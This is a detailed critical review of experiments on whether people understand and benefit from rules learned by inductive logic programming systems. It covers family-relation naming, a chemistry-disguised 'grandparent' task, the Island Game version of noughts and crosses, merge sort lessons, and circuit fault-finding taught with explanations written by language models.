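The link between names and scores has at least three possible explanations. Knowing that `p` means "grandparent" may help people answer. Answering seven questions may help people discover the name. Or students who are good at logic may do better at both.

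Schmid and colleagues expected that having a name for a relation would make the questions easier, so they varied when students had to think of one. Students who had to do so before answering the questions did not, in general, score higher, which surprised the investigators. The experiment thus shows that people who can name a relation tend to understand it, but not that naming causes the understanding.

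The experiment also doesn't show that names are useless. The request made students think of a name, but not necessarily the right one, and a student who settles on "grandson" may do worse as a result. The two groups also differed less than the design suggests. Students who named each relation afterwards knew from the second relation onwards that they would be asked, so they may have thought of a name early, as some students in the pilot did without being prompted. The first relation was the only one on which one group had a reason to look for a name and the other did not.

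Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that the result did not confirm that thinking about names for intermediate concepts helps. Their interpretation is narrower than what the experiment tested, because all students had to name the target relation and only those who saw `p1` also had to name an intermediate concept.

A more direct test would give one group the correct name and another group none. Learning systems usually leave invented predicates unnamed, so for learned rules someone would first have to supply the names. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models for this and reports that they found suitable names in most of the cases it tried. The test could use rules with and without such names.

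### Applying a rule without its name

People can answer most questions about a relation that they cannot name. On "grandfather", 46 of the 78 students gave an incorrect name but still averaged 5.15 out of 7, far above the 3 expected from guessing. On "great-grandparent", the 18 who gave an incorrect name averaged 5.78. A test of naming alone would have failed more than half of the students on "grandfather".

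These students may not all have been applying the right rule. The 23 who misnamed "grandparent" averaged 5.04 correct answers, close to the five a student would get by taking the rule to mean "grandfather". Many of them may have been correctly applying a slightly wrong concept. Scores in this group varied widely (standard deviation 2.12), so it probably also included students who had the rule exactly right and others who were partly guessing.

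About half of the students had the version of "grandfather" with `p1`. If its rule was the one that the papers print, an accurate name for it would have counted as wrong. That could help explain why "grandfather" had the fewest correct names despite having the shortest program in the experiment, although it was also the first relation that students met. In that case, some of the 46 understood the program better than the students whose answers counted as correct.

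"Ancestor" is the exception. The 39 students who misnamed it averaged 3.08, about what they would get by guessing. Their typical answer, "related", is true of almost everyone in the tree, so it gives little help in deciding who is whose ancestor. Students who misname a concept can therefore perform well or no better than chance, depending on how far their concept is from the right one.

### Public names and the invented predicate

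Students who saw `father` and `mother` scored higher on average on all four relations than those who saw `q1` and `q2`. Schmid and colleagues conclude that public names make programs easier to understand, but the difference was significant at the 0.05 level only for "grandfather" (an estimated 1.55 answers, p = 0.03). For "great-grandparent" the estimate was 1.12 answers (p = 0.069). Fürnkranz and colleagues add that public names did not consistently make people answer faster.

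Even for "grandfather", the effect of public names depended on which version of the program students saw. The statistical model includes an interaction of −2.52 (p = 0.017) between public names and the invented predicate. The figure of 1.55 is therefore the effect for only one version, and the effect for the other is 1.55 − 2.52 = −0.97. Public names went with about one and a half more correct answers on one version and about one fewer on the other. The signs of the other coefficients suggest that the improvement was on the version with `p1`.

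Private names may also have hidden less than the investigators intended. Most of the students who saw only codes still gave the usual names for family relations. The diagram was shaped like a family tree, and replacing `father` with `q1` conceals very little from a student who recognises it. A small difference between public and private names here does not mean that names would matter little on a less familiar subject.

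A theory from psychology suggests that an invented predicate should help. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, whom Muggleton cites in his 2024 lecture on comprehensibility, holds that people understand a statement by building a mental model of each way it could be true, and make mistakes when these models overload their working memory. Without `p1`, the program for "great-grandparent" lists eight separate chains of fathers and mothers. With `p1`, a reader can think of a single chain of three parents, and the text shrinks from 96 symbols to 24.

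Schmid and colleagues therefore expected `p1` to make the most difference on this relation. They found a benefit only among students who saw private names and gave their own name afterwards. In this group, the about ten students with `p1` scored an estimated 1.59 answers higher than the about ten without it (p = 0.09). Schmid and colleagues call this a partial confirmation of H3, arguing that these students had the hardest task and so the most to gain from a shorter program. That is plausible, but H3 did not mention this condition, and a result with p = 0.09 in one of four subgroups is weak support.

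The students who saw `p1` in "great-grandparent" had already seen it in "grandfather", where they read the two rules that define it and tried to name it. Any advantage on the later program may therefore depend on their familiarity with `p1`, and a newly invented auxiliary relation might help less.

`p1` did not seem to help with "ancestor". The highest average on that relation came from students who had private names and no invented predicate. Schmid and colleagues found this astonishing and have no explanation for it. In groups of about ten, one or two strong students can produce such a result.

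### Naming time

H4 predicts that people who take a long time to name a relation will probably get it wrong. On three of the four relations, students who gave the correct name were faster on average than those who gave a wrong one. The difference was significant only for "grandfather" without `p1` (b = 0.31, p = 0.007). Schmid and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the time, so if they used natural logarithms, students who misnamed that relation took about 36 percent longer.

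The result for "ancestor" was the opposite. In the version with `p1`, students who gave no name spent significantly less time than those who gave the correct one (p = 0.039), about 39 percent less on the same assumption. They seem to have given up early, while others took the time to work out the recursion. Only seven students overall gave no name for "ancestor", and only some of them saw `p1`, so the comparison is based on very few people.

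Schmid and colleagues suggest using naming time in teaching. If a reader does not quickly name a predicate, the system could offer examples, for instance by highlighting every pair in the tree for which the relation holds. The result for "ancestor" shows a problem with this, because a system that waits for people to hesitate would not help those who give up at once. The system would also have to respond when someone leaves the name blank.

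### How many of the results are secure

Schmid and colleagues ran many statistical tests on small groups. A model with three factors has seven effects: one for each factor, one for each of the three pairs and one for all three together. For four relations, that makes 28 tests, of which one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance if nothing had any effect. The researchers report two such results for the scores, both on "grandfather". For naming time, they compared wrong names and missing names with correct ones in two versions of each of four programs. Two of these 16 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

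Neither pair of results would be significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The correlation between score and time would be, as would the differences in score between correct and incorrect namers. This fits the investigators' verdicts, except that "partially confirmed" is generous for H3, which depends on a single result that was not significant even before correction.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also doubted in 2018 that anyone could yet test the effect of structure on realistic problems. Learning systems could handle simple subjects such as families, but none was powerful enough to learn deeply structured theories of more complicated ones. A three-rule program is a weak test of an invented predicate, because a reader who ignores the structure can still understand the program.

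### Where the procedure differs from the definitions

The definition of comprehensibility requires people to answer from memory after brief study, but students in the experiment could study the program for as long as they liked and had it next to the questions. The scores therefore measure how well people can work out answers with the program in front of them.

The difference matters most for H3. Three rules are much easier to remember than eight, so a memory test would probably have favoured the version of "great-grandparent" with `p1`. But the program was on the screen, so students with the long version could look up the rule they needed. This may have removed one of the main advantages of a compact program, and the weak support for H3 is little evidence of how people would manage from memory.

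The questions also used less new material than the definition suggests. They were about the same family tree that students had studied on the first page, so students already had the people and facts, and only the answers were new. A student who had learned to find grandparents by looking at the diagram could do well without being able to apply the rule to another family.

The investigators also measured time differently from its definition. Inspection time is the time people spend on a program before they apply it, but the investigators measured from when the program appeared until the student had answered all seven questions. A student who understood the program in thirty seconds and then checked every answer carefully would count as slow. The correlation of −0.38 is therefore between accuracy and time for the whole task, so H1, which concerns study time alone, remains untested. For students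 who named first, the measured time would also include the naming, unless the investigators subtracted it.

Naming time ran from the moment the request for a name appeared. It excluded the time students spent studying the program on the first page and, for half of them, the time they spent answering seven questions about the relation. That half had far more opportunity to find a name before timing began than the students who had to name first. In the versions with `p1`, the measured time covered two names instead of one, so Schmid and colleagues analysed the versions separately.

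Of the three measures, recognition comes closest to its definition, because `p` was a private name in every version. The share of students who named it correctly was 0.36 for "grandfather", 0.64 for "grandparent", 0.69 for "great-grandparent" and 0.41 for "ancestor". But the raters judged only the names for `p`. Students who saw `p1` also had to name it, and a correct answer would have shown that they recognised it as "parent". Neither paper reports how many did, so the experiment gives no recognition score for the invented predicate.

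## Explanations compared with learning from examples alone

Every student in the family experiment saw a program, so the experiment couldn't show whether they learned anything from the programs that they wouldn't have learned from examples alone. Michie's ultra-strong criterion depends on that comparison, and Muggleton and colleagues made it in a second experiment in December 2016. The participants were 43 cognitive science students at Osnabrück with a good background in Prolog and logic.

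### "Grandparent" disguised as chemistry

People pick up "grandparent" from a few examples because they already have the concept. Muggleton and colleagues therefore disguised it as fictitious chemistry. Students had to imagine that they worked in a laboratory and had tested substances called `aa`, `ab` and so on for two reactions. The observation `q1(ab,ac)` meant that reaction q1 turns `ab` into `ac`. The 21 observations were the facts about fathers and mothers from the family tree under new names.

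The students also saw ten test results. Five pairs of substances were "exothermic", meaning that the chain of reactions from one to the other gives off light or heat, and five were not. The learning system Metagol had produced four rules for this relation, one for each combination of q1 and q2 in two steps. The last of them covers q2 followed by q1:

```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

The four rules are the same as those for "grandparent" without the invented predicate. A pair is exothermic if any two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second.

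Students had a fair chance of finding this out from the test results, because the ten pairs together rule out most of the obvious wrong answers. The five exothermic pairs cover all four combinations of q1 and q2. Of the other five pairs, two are one reaction apart, one is three reactions apart, one is an exothermic pair in reverse, and one has no chain of reactions between its members.

Muggleton and colleagues randomly assigned the students to two groups. In one group, 22 students saw the observations and test results, tried to write down the rule, and answered seven questions of the same kind as those in the family experiment. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered an equivalent set of questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead of the first test, so that both groups spent similar time and effort, and then saw the rules and took the second test.

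Only 13 of the 22 students tried to write a rule, and one of them got it right. One of the others wrote just the last of Metagol's four rules, which covers two of the five exothermic pairs. The table gives the mean scores out of 7, excluding the student who found the rule and got full marks on both tests.

| Group | After the examples | After the machine's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
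| Rules at once (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

Leaving this student out makes little difference. With the full marks included, the group's means would be 2.0 and 5.3.

Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They also infer that people find some relations hard to learn from examples but easy to understand once someone states the rule.

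### How much of the gain came from the rules

The mean of 1.76 is below the 3 expected from guessing. One likely reason is that students who had no idea ticked "don't know", which scores nothing. Nine of the 22 did not attempt a rule. In the family experiment, the investigators excluded anyone who ticked "don't know" on more than half the questions, but here they kept all 43 participants.

Wrong rules could also have lowered scores below chance. If the chemistry questions were the family questions with new names, the student who wrote only the last of the four rules and applied it faithfully would get two of the seven right, because most of the correct answers are "true" and a rule that is too narrow often returns "false".

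The increase from 1.76 to 5.24 therefore overstates what the rules added. If everyone had guessed when unsure, the first mean would have been about 3 and the increase about 2.2 questions. That is still a clear gain, but some of it may come from practice, since these students had already worked with the material and taken a similar test.

Comparing the two groups avoids the practice problem. Students who saw the rules at once averaged 4.33, which is 2.57 more than the other group scored from the examples. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p < 0.001, though Muggleton and colleagues did not report this test. They compared the same students before and after, and used the group that saw the rules at once to check whether trying to find the rule first affects how well people apply it. They predicted that it would not, and the difference between students who tried first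 (5.24) and those who did not (4.33) was not significant (p = 0.119). But with 21 students in each group, the test could easily miss a real difference of one question.

A mean of 4.33 is also not very high. It is a comprehensibility of 0.62, only 1.33 questions better than guessing. The 78 students in the family experiment averaged 5.91 on "grandparent", which has the same structure. They were different people and had already practised on "grandfather", but they also had a family tree to look at and a concept to recognise, so the rules may be harder to apply than the family experiment suggested.

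A more basic question is what the second test measured, because Muggleton and colleagues do not state whether the rules stayed on the screen while students answered. The rules probably did, since they describe the presentation as analogous to the first experiment, in which the program was next to the questions. The 21 observations must also have stayed, because hardly anyone could remember that many.

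If the rules were visible, the experiment compared finding a rule with following one, which is almost always easier. A machine that supplied the answers to the seven questions could raise every score to 7 without teaching anyone anything. Rules are more useful than an answer key because they also work for other substances, but the questions were about the same observations that students had just studied. The experiment shows that people can use a learned rule that they could not find for themselves. A test with new substances and without the rules in view would show more clearly whether they had learned it.

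### The explanatory effect

Ai and colleagues turned the comparison into a number. They define the explanatory effect as the accuracy of people who studied a machine's explanation minus the accuracy of people who learned from the examples alone:

E_ex = C_ex − C

Both accuracies are for the same target program and are averaged over people from the same group, H. The machine's theory is beneficial to H if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. In the chemistry experiment, the difference between the two groups gives an effect of (4.33 − 1.76) / 7 = 0.37. If the students who saw only examples had scored at the guessing level, the effect would have been 0.19, so how "don't know" answers are counted can roughly halve it.

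Under this definition, an explanation can be harmful even if the people who receive it improve. If they improve from 40 to 60 percent while self-learners improve from 40 to 70 percent, the explanation is harmful. The definition covers only performance on the task, so an explanation that makes people overconfident would not count as harmful unless it also made them less accurate.

Two measured means are almost never exactly equal, so the sign of their difference is not enough to show that an explanation helped or harmed learning. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* says that a theory has no observable effect if the difference is zero. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* recommends a t-test or something similar, and says that a theory cannot be classed as beneficial or harmful if the difference is not significant. A small study that finds no significant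 difference has not shown that an explanation has no effect.

### A familiar game with a new surface

Ai and colleagues moved from classification to strategy, beginning with noughts and crosses. Their learning system, MIPlain, learned rules for positions that the first player (X) can win in one, two or three of their own moves. The rules use pairs, where a pair is two marks of the same player in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, X should make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none. O can then block only one pair, and X completes the other. In the program, `number_of_pairs(A,x,2)` means that X has two pairs on board A.

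To win in three moves, X first has to make a single pair, which forces O to block it and leaves a position that X can win in two more moves. Suppose X holds the top left corner and O the middle of the top row. If X takes the bottom left corner, O has to block on the left edge. X then takes the centre and has two pairs. But if X takes the bottom right corner, O blocks in the centre and makes a pair in the middle column, so X has to block and loses the initiative. Both moves give X exactly one pair, so a player who remembers only the first part of the rule has no reason to prefer the bottom left corner.

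Explanations had no consistent effect in trials with ordinary noughts and crosses on three groups: undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues think the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They therefore designed the Island Game, a task isomorphic to noughts and crosses. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling all of an island or three territories with the same resource. These wins match the eight winning lines of noughts and crosses, since the three islands can stand for the rows and five resources can stand for the three columns and two diagonals. The centre square is on a row, a column and both diagonals, so its territory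 has three resources. The possible moves and wins stay the same, but the pattern that makes a line easy to see disappears.

The experiment had the following stages.

1. Participants learned the rules of the game and played a practice game against a computer that moved at random.
2. In a pre-test, they chose a move in 15 positions, five for each length of win.
3. In training, they learned what a pair is and then chose between two moves in nine positions. After each choice, everyone found out which move was right. Those in the explanation group also saw a text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, showing why one move was right and the other wrong.
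4. In a post-test, they chose a move in 15 positions that were rotated or mirrored versions of those in the pre-test.
5. Some participants then described the strategy behind six of their moves.

This design is better than the chemistry experiment in two ways. Participants took the post-test under the same conditions as the pre-test, without explanations, so they had to remember what they had learned. Both groups also saw labelled examples, so the only difference between them was the explanation. However, both groups learned about pairs, which MIPlain's rules depend on. The self-learners therefore received part of the explanation's content, so the experiment probably underestimates the value of the complete explanation.

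### Results for wins in one, two and three moves

Ninety people took part through Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose pre-test scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, 29 in each group, to exclude people who already played well and people who struggled with the interface. This is a reasonable way to make an effect easier to detect, but the results describe only average players and exclude about a third of the participants.

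For wins in two moves, people who got explanations had similar pre-test scores to self-learners but did better on the post-test (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, the groups did not differ significantly. For wins in three moves, the groups again started level, but the scores of those who got explanations fell (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues describe this as significantly worse than self-learning, as their definition of harm requires. However, they report the p-value in a sentence about the explanation group's own decline, so it is unclear whether it refers to that decline or to the comparison with self-learners.

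Because there are three tests, one for each length of win, a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The harm would be significant at that threshold, but the benefit would not.

Ai and colleagues also tested 13 students at the University of Bamberg, after many others had dropped out. Nine were in the explanation group and four learned by themselves. Exclusions based on pre-test scores reduced these groups to seven and two. The researchers found no significant effect, but with only two people in one group they were very unlikely to find one.

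The harm is surprising because both groups saw the same positions and right answers, so people given explanations could have ignored them and done as well as the self-learners. Ai and colleagues suggest that participants learned only part of the strategy for three-move wins. Partial learning could make play worse, as in the example with the two corners, because someone who looks for "a move that makes one pair" may stop looking ahead. Alternatively, the long explanations may have distracted people from the examples or tired them out. The experiment does not show which of these happened.

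### Scoring what participants wrote

Thirty of the Mechanical Turk participants and all 13 students described their strategies in writing. They saw six of their own post-test moves, one at a time, and Ai and colleagues scored each answer on five levels. The examples are for wins in two moves.

| Level | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that fits the higher levels | "Follow the instructions." |
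| 1 | At least one element of the learned strategy | The move gives me a pair |
| 2 | All elements of the strategy | The move stops the opponent and gets two attacks |
| 3 | All elements, unambiguously and in the program's order | The move gives two attacks and keeps the opponent from getting a pair |
| 4 | Why the elements lead to a win | With two pairs and the opponent blocked, the opponent can stop only one of them |

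Answers at level 3 or 4 count as high quality. Ai and colleagues report them separately for four groups. Added together, the 258 answers look like this:

| Win in | High-quality answers | Share of correct moves | Other answers | Share of correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 32 | 97% | 38 | 32% |
| Two moves | 13 | 85% | 89 | 49% |
| Three moves | 0 | – | 86 | 57% |

People who described the strategy well had usually made the right move. For wins in three moves, nobody gave a high-quality description, but people who mentioned more elements were more accurate. Ai and colleagues conclude that written answers reflect comprehension.

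Part of this relationship follows from the procedure. Participants had to explain a particular move, and it is hard to explain correctly why a move wins when it is wrong. Some wrote what they should have done instead, but others may have understood the strategy and described the mistake they had made. The sample of moves was also skewed, because Ai and colleagues chose wrong moves first, then moves on which the person had hesitated, and then confident correct ones. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of how well people played overall.

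The scale also gives higher scores to answers that resemble MIPlain's program, so a player who found a different but equally effective strategy would get a low score. This may be why 57 percent of the moves in the three-move positions were correct even though none of the descriptions reached level 3. People can often apply a concept without being able to describe it in the expected words, as with naming in the family experiment.

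Explanations seemed to improve the answers about wins in two moves. Among students, 9 of 23 answers were of high quality with explanations and 1 of 9 without. Even if every answer came from a different person, a gap at least this large in favor of explanations would occur by chance about one time in eight. Among the Mechanical Turk participants, the figures were 2 of 37 and 1 of 33. Ai and colleagues consider the hypothesis confirmed for two-move wins, but these numbers are too small to support it. People who had just read an explanation could also repeat its wording, which would raise their score on a scale based on the program.

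### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed a cognitive window to account for why the same kind of explanation helped in one case and harmed in another. The window consists of two conjectured limits on a learned program, one on how much there is to learn and one on how much work it takes to apply.

The limit on learning assumes that people learn a rule by searching through possible programs, and that they can search only so many. MIPlain builds each rule from a template, called a meta-rule, by filling its places with known relations. If there are m templates, p relations and at most j conditions in a rule, each rule has 1 + j places to fill, counting the one on the left of the `:-` sign. This allows at most m·p^(1+j) different rules. For programs of n rules, the number of possibilities is

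B(P,H) = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

where n is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group H can comprehend. The conjecture is that an explanation is harmful if its program comes from a larger space than B.

In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32. Ai and colleagues set n, the limit on the number of rules, at 4 for the students and 2 for the Mechanical Turk participants, which gives spaces of 32⁴ (about a million) and 32² (1,024) programs. The program for wins in three moves has seven rules when the rules for two-move wins are included, so its space of 32⁷ programs, or about 34 billion, exceeds both limits.

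The other limit depends on the cognitive cost introduced earlier, which is 34 for finding one legal move in noughts and crosses. Ai and colleagues compare the cognitive cost of the learned program with that of a program that uses as few basic relations as possible. They conjecture that explaining the learned program cannot help if its cognitive cost is not lower, because people could just as well work out the solution directly.

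This comparison uses MIGO, an earlier system whose only background knowledge is how to make a move and how to recognise a win. Its rule for winning in two moves is to find a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that prevents X from winning next. Someone who follows this rule has to check the opponent's replies one by one instead of counting pairs. For wins in one move, both programs simply make a move that wins, so the explanation offers no shortcut and the conjecture predicts no benefit.

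The predictions and the results for the 58 Mechanical Turk participants compare as follows.

| Win in | Rules in the program | Cheaper than MIGO's program? | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No | No benefit | No significant difference |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Benefit possible | Benefit (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Harm | Harm (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues regard both conjectures as confirmed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for different reasons in each case.

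### Whether the limits were measured independently

The limit on learning, n, can predict harm only if it is estimated independently of that harm. Ai and colleagues estimated it from the participants' written strategies. The program for three-move wins has four conditions about pairs. Few answers from the Mechanical Turk participants mentioned more than one of them, and few from the students mentioned more than two. The first of these conditions appears in the program's second rule and the next in its fourth, which is presumably why Ai and colleagues set the limits at two and four rules.

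These answers came from the same experiment, after the same training, and concerned the same strategy that the limit is supposed to explain. A person who had not understood the three-move strategy would describe it incompletely and also play it badly. The finding that people did badly with a program they could not describe therefore nearly restates the link between written answers and accuracy, and does not show that the number of rules caused the problem. Some of the answers came from self-learners, who had never seen an explanation of the program. And because Ai and colleagues asked first about wrong and hesitant moves, the answers probably make people's limits look lower than they are.

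The exact value of n hardly matters for the result either. The three programs have one, two and seven rules, so any limit from two to six would have given the same predictions. Comparing 32⁷ with 32⁴ adds nothing, because with the same templates and relations it amounts to comparing seven rules with four. The only program above the limit was also the one for the hardest positions, which require the most looking ahead, so the results cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The students' scores are a further problem, because they showed no significant harm even though seven rules exceed the students' limit too.

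Independent evidence for the limit would require measuring n beforehand, for example by finding how many rules of an unrelated program people from the same population can learn. Explaining one strategy with programs of three, four, five and six rules would also help. If harm began at the length predicted by the earlier measurement, that would support the limit.

The limit on cost is not circular in this way, because Ai and colleagues calculate it from the programs without any data from people. But only the win in one move tests it, and there it predicts no benefit. One would expect to find no significant benefit if the conjecture were true, but also if the groups were too small or the task too easy for an explanation to add much. Under the stricter rule in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, this result cannot be classified.

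The cost calculation also favours MIPlain's rules, because Ai and colleagues treat a basic relation as a single step and ignore the work it involves. Stating that X has two pairs on a given board scores 13, with one point for the relation, ten for the board and one each for the player and the number. A person has to check up to eight lines to find out whether the statement is true, and in the Island Game those lines are no longer visible as lines. Counting pairs may still be easier than going through every reply, but the formula doesn't establish this. Ai and colleagues recorded response times for every question, and could have used them to check whether people take longer over moves with a higher calculated cost.

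## Teaching procedures and chess concepts, and testing for transfer

In the Island Game, people had to find one good move at a time. Procedures such as sorting a pile or tracking down a fault take many steps, and someone who has learned one should also be able to use it on material that looks different, which psychologists call transfer. The experiments described so far hardly tested transfer, because their questions used material people had already seen or close copies of it. Three later studies tested it more fully, using sorting, fault-finding and chess.

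### Merge sort in two lessons

Merge sort relies on two sorted rows being easy to combine. It compares the first item of each row, takes the smaller one, and repeats until one row is empty, then adds whatever is left of the other row. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it starts by treating each number as a row of one. Merging neighbours gives three rows: 4 6, 2 5 and 1 3. Merging the first two gives 2 4 5 6, and merging that with 1 3 puts all six numbers in order.

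Ai, Langer, Muggleton and Schmid chose this procedure for *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* because it can be taught in two lessons, one on merging and one on sorting. A version of Metagol, the system from the chemistry experiment, learned both. It needed three rules for sorting if it had already learned to merge, and five if it had not.

The investigators expected people to benefit from the same order, sorting better if they learned to merge first. They estimated the difficulty of learning a program by multiplying its number of rules by the logarithm of the number of predicates available, which roughly reflects how many programs a learner would have to search through. The estimate for sorting is 3 × ln 8 ≈ 6.2 for someone who has already learned to merge and 5 × ln 6 ≈ 9.0 for someone who hasn't.

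To stop people from relying on what they knew about numbers, the investigators used fruits with hidden weights and a balance scale that compared two fruits at a time. The merging lesson had six questions. Each showed two rows of fruit already in order and asked which of two merged rows was correct. Everyone then learned the right answer. The explanation groups also saw texts and pictures, based on the learned rules, showing the right and wrong sequences of steps.

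The sorting lesson had four questions, each with six to ten fruits. Participants learned how many comparisons a robot had needed and tried to use fewer. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, because it would have revealed merging to participants who took the sorting lesson first. The final test therefore measured whether an explanation of merging helps people with sorting, a larger procedure that can include merging.

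Half the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Some in each half got explanations of merging, which made four groups. Everyone finished with a test of eight sorting questions. The investigators recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk, gave them a short reasoning test with abstract shapes, and analysed the 79 who scored within one standard deviation of the mean on it.

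### How the investigators scored a sorted row

A row with one fruit out of place is better than a random one, so the investigators gave partial credit. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a person's order with the correct one:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of fruits and d is how many places a fruit is from its correct position. In the row 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, the 6 is three places off and the 3, 4 and 5 are each one place off. The sum of the squared distances is 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66.

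A perfectly reversed row has a ρ of −1, although the person has clearly sorted it and only mixed up the direction. The investigators therefore dropped the minus sign from negative values and halved them, so a reversed row scores 0.5. As a result, someone who puts the fruits in random order would average between 0.2 and 0.3 rather than zero, depending on how many fruits there are.

The score also does not measure how often people used the scale. Merge sort's main advantage is that it needs fewer comparisons, but someone who compares every pair can still get full marks. The score reflects this advantage only indirectly, because fewer comparisons may mean fewer mistakes.

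### The effects of lesson order and explanations

People who learned merging first did better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, whichever lesson came first. The published averages for each strategy, combined with how often people used it, give approximate mean scores for the four groups. The table also shows the strategy whose use rose most in each group between the sorting lesson and the test.

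| First lesson | Explanations of merging | Mean sorting score | Strategy that rose most | Share of answers, lesson → test | People who used it at least once, lesson → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | 0.75 | Quick sort | 17.5% → 24% | 7 → 13 of 20 |
| Merging | No | 0.83 | Merge sort | 2.5% → 10% | 2 → 9 of 20 |
| Sorting | Yes | 0.71 | Dictionary sort | 5% → 14% | 4 → 10 of 20 |
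| Sorting | No | 0.70 | Insertion sort | 18% → 24% | 7 → 18 of 19 |

Learning merging first thus raised scores by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The investigators attribute this to people having fewer programs to search through. A simpler explanation may be that people who learned merging first had practiced sorting more recently. Their sorting lesson came just before the sorting test, while the others had the merging lesson in between. The investigators acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out when the order of the lessons varies. They could have added a group that did an unrelated task between the sorting lesson and the test.

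The reported p-value may also be too low. With 79 people, an F of 10.4 would give p ≈ 0.002. The reported value better fits an analysis of all 632 answers, which would wrongly treat each person's eight answers as independent.

As the investigators had predicted, explanations made no difference to how well people merged. Metagol's merging program is the simplest one that its basic relations allow, so under the cognitive window, explaining it gives people no easier way to merge. This null result only weakly supports the theory, as with one-move wins in the Island Game.

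### Which strategies people used

The balance scale left a record of which fruits each person compared and in what order. The investigators matched these records against 24 sorting programs. To match, a person and a program had to compare largely the same pairs in a similar order. In insertion sort, people take one fruit at a time and find its place in the row sorted so far. Dictionary sort is similar but finds the place by repeatedly halving the row. In quick sort, people pick one fruit, divide the others into lighter and heavier ones, and then do the same with each pile.

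The researchers take the results as evidence that novices rediscovered efficient methods. The number of users rose significantly for quick sort, merge sort and insertion sort. However, the researchers counted anyone who used a strategy at least once as a user, and the test had eight questions while the lesson had only four. Someone who has a one-in-five chance of using a strategy on each question has a 59 percent chance of using it at least once in four questions and an 83 percent chance in eight. This explains how the number of people using insertion sort could rise from 7 to 18 when its share of answers rose only from 18 to 24 percent.

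The strongest evidence of transfer is for merge sort. Its share of answers quadrupled among people who learned merging first without explanations, but only to 16 of 160. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, the share in the test was 2.5 percent. If the explanations had helped people apply merging to sorting, we would expect the group that received them to have the higher share.

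The investigators nevertheless count one benefit of explanations as confirmed. The group that received explanations and learned merging first moved towards quick sort, and its quick-sort answers scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.73 for its other answers (p = 0.043). A two-sided t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.08, so the reported value may come from a one-sided test. The quick-sort answers may also have scored higher because people who can carry out quick sort are better at sorting in general. Nobody taught the participants quick sort, so the link to the explanations of merging is a conjecture.

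### Finding a fault with as few tests as possible

*LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy* (preprint, September 2025, since revised) describes the same four people's next study, which taught a strategy for choosing tests. In its main task, a circuit has one faulty gate, so a bulb stays dark. A person can supply power to a cable partway along. If the bulb lights up, the fault is before that cable, and if it stays dark, the fault is elsewhere. The best first test divides the suspected gates into two groups as evenly as possible, because either result then rules out about half of them.

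Participants chose only the first test, and Ai, Langer and colleagues scored it by how much information it could be expected to give. If p is the share of gates in the smaller group, the information in bits is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

With eight gates, a four–four split gives 1 bit, a two–six split gives 0.81 and a one–seven split gives 0.54. Each choice's score was its value in bits divided by the highest value available in that circuit, so the best choice always scored 1.

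This is fairer than marking every choice except the best one as wrong, but it still gives poor choices high scores. In an unbranched chain of eight gates with a test point between each pair of neighbours, random picks would average 0.80. The circuits in the study had branches, so the average for guessing would differ. If it was also high, there was little room for an explanation to raise scores.

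### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier studies, experts had turned learned rules into readable text by hand, a step that Ai, Langer and colleagues wanted to automate. A learning system called Hopper produced five short programs, each using earlier ones. The first finds the gates whose current can reach the bulb only through a given point, and the last picks the best test. Two language models trained on code, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder V2 15B, described the programs in plain English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined the descriptions into an explanation.

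Three LLMs, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, scored the explanations in place of human readers. They scored explanations from this process higher than those a reasoning model wrote without the coding models' help. They also preferred them to the handmade explanations from the Island Game and the sorting study, which they judged to have too little context and depth.

The judges did not reliably assess correctness. A reasoning model, working directly from a description of the task, wrote an explanation with a basic mistake about branching circuits, yet the three judges scored it 8, 6 and 9. Ai, Langer and colleagues therefore read the top quarter of explanations themselves and chose one for each of the three lessons, giving correctness priority over the scores.

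For comparison, an expert wrote a short explanation for each lesson. The 38-word explanation for choosing a test tells the reader to note the sizes of the two groups for every possible test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated explanation makes the same point in about 320 words, with headings, lists and invented names such as "Circuit Divider".

### The trial and its transfer tasks

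Ai, Langer and colleagues recruited 150 people through the online platform Prolific and excluded six who took more than two minutes per question on average. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned by themselves, 62 got the generated explanations and 42 got the expert's. All three groups practised on circuits and saw whether their answers were right. The two groups with explanations also saw the relevant parts of the circuit highlighted.

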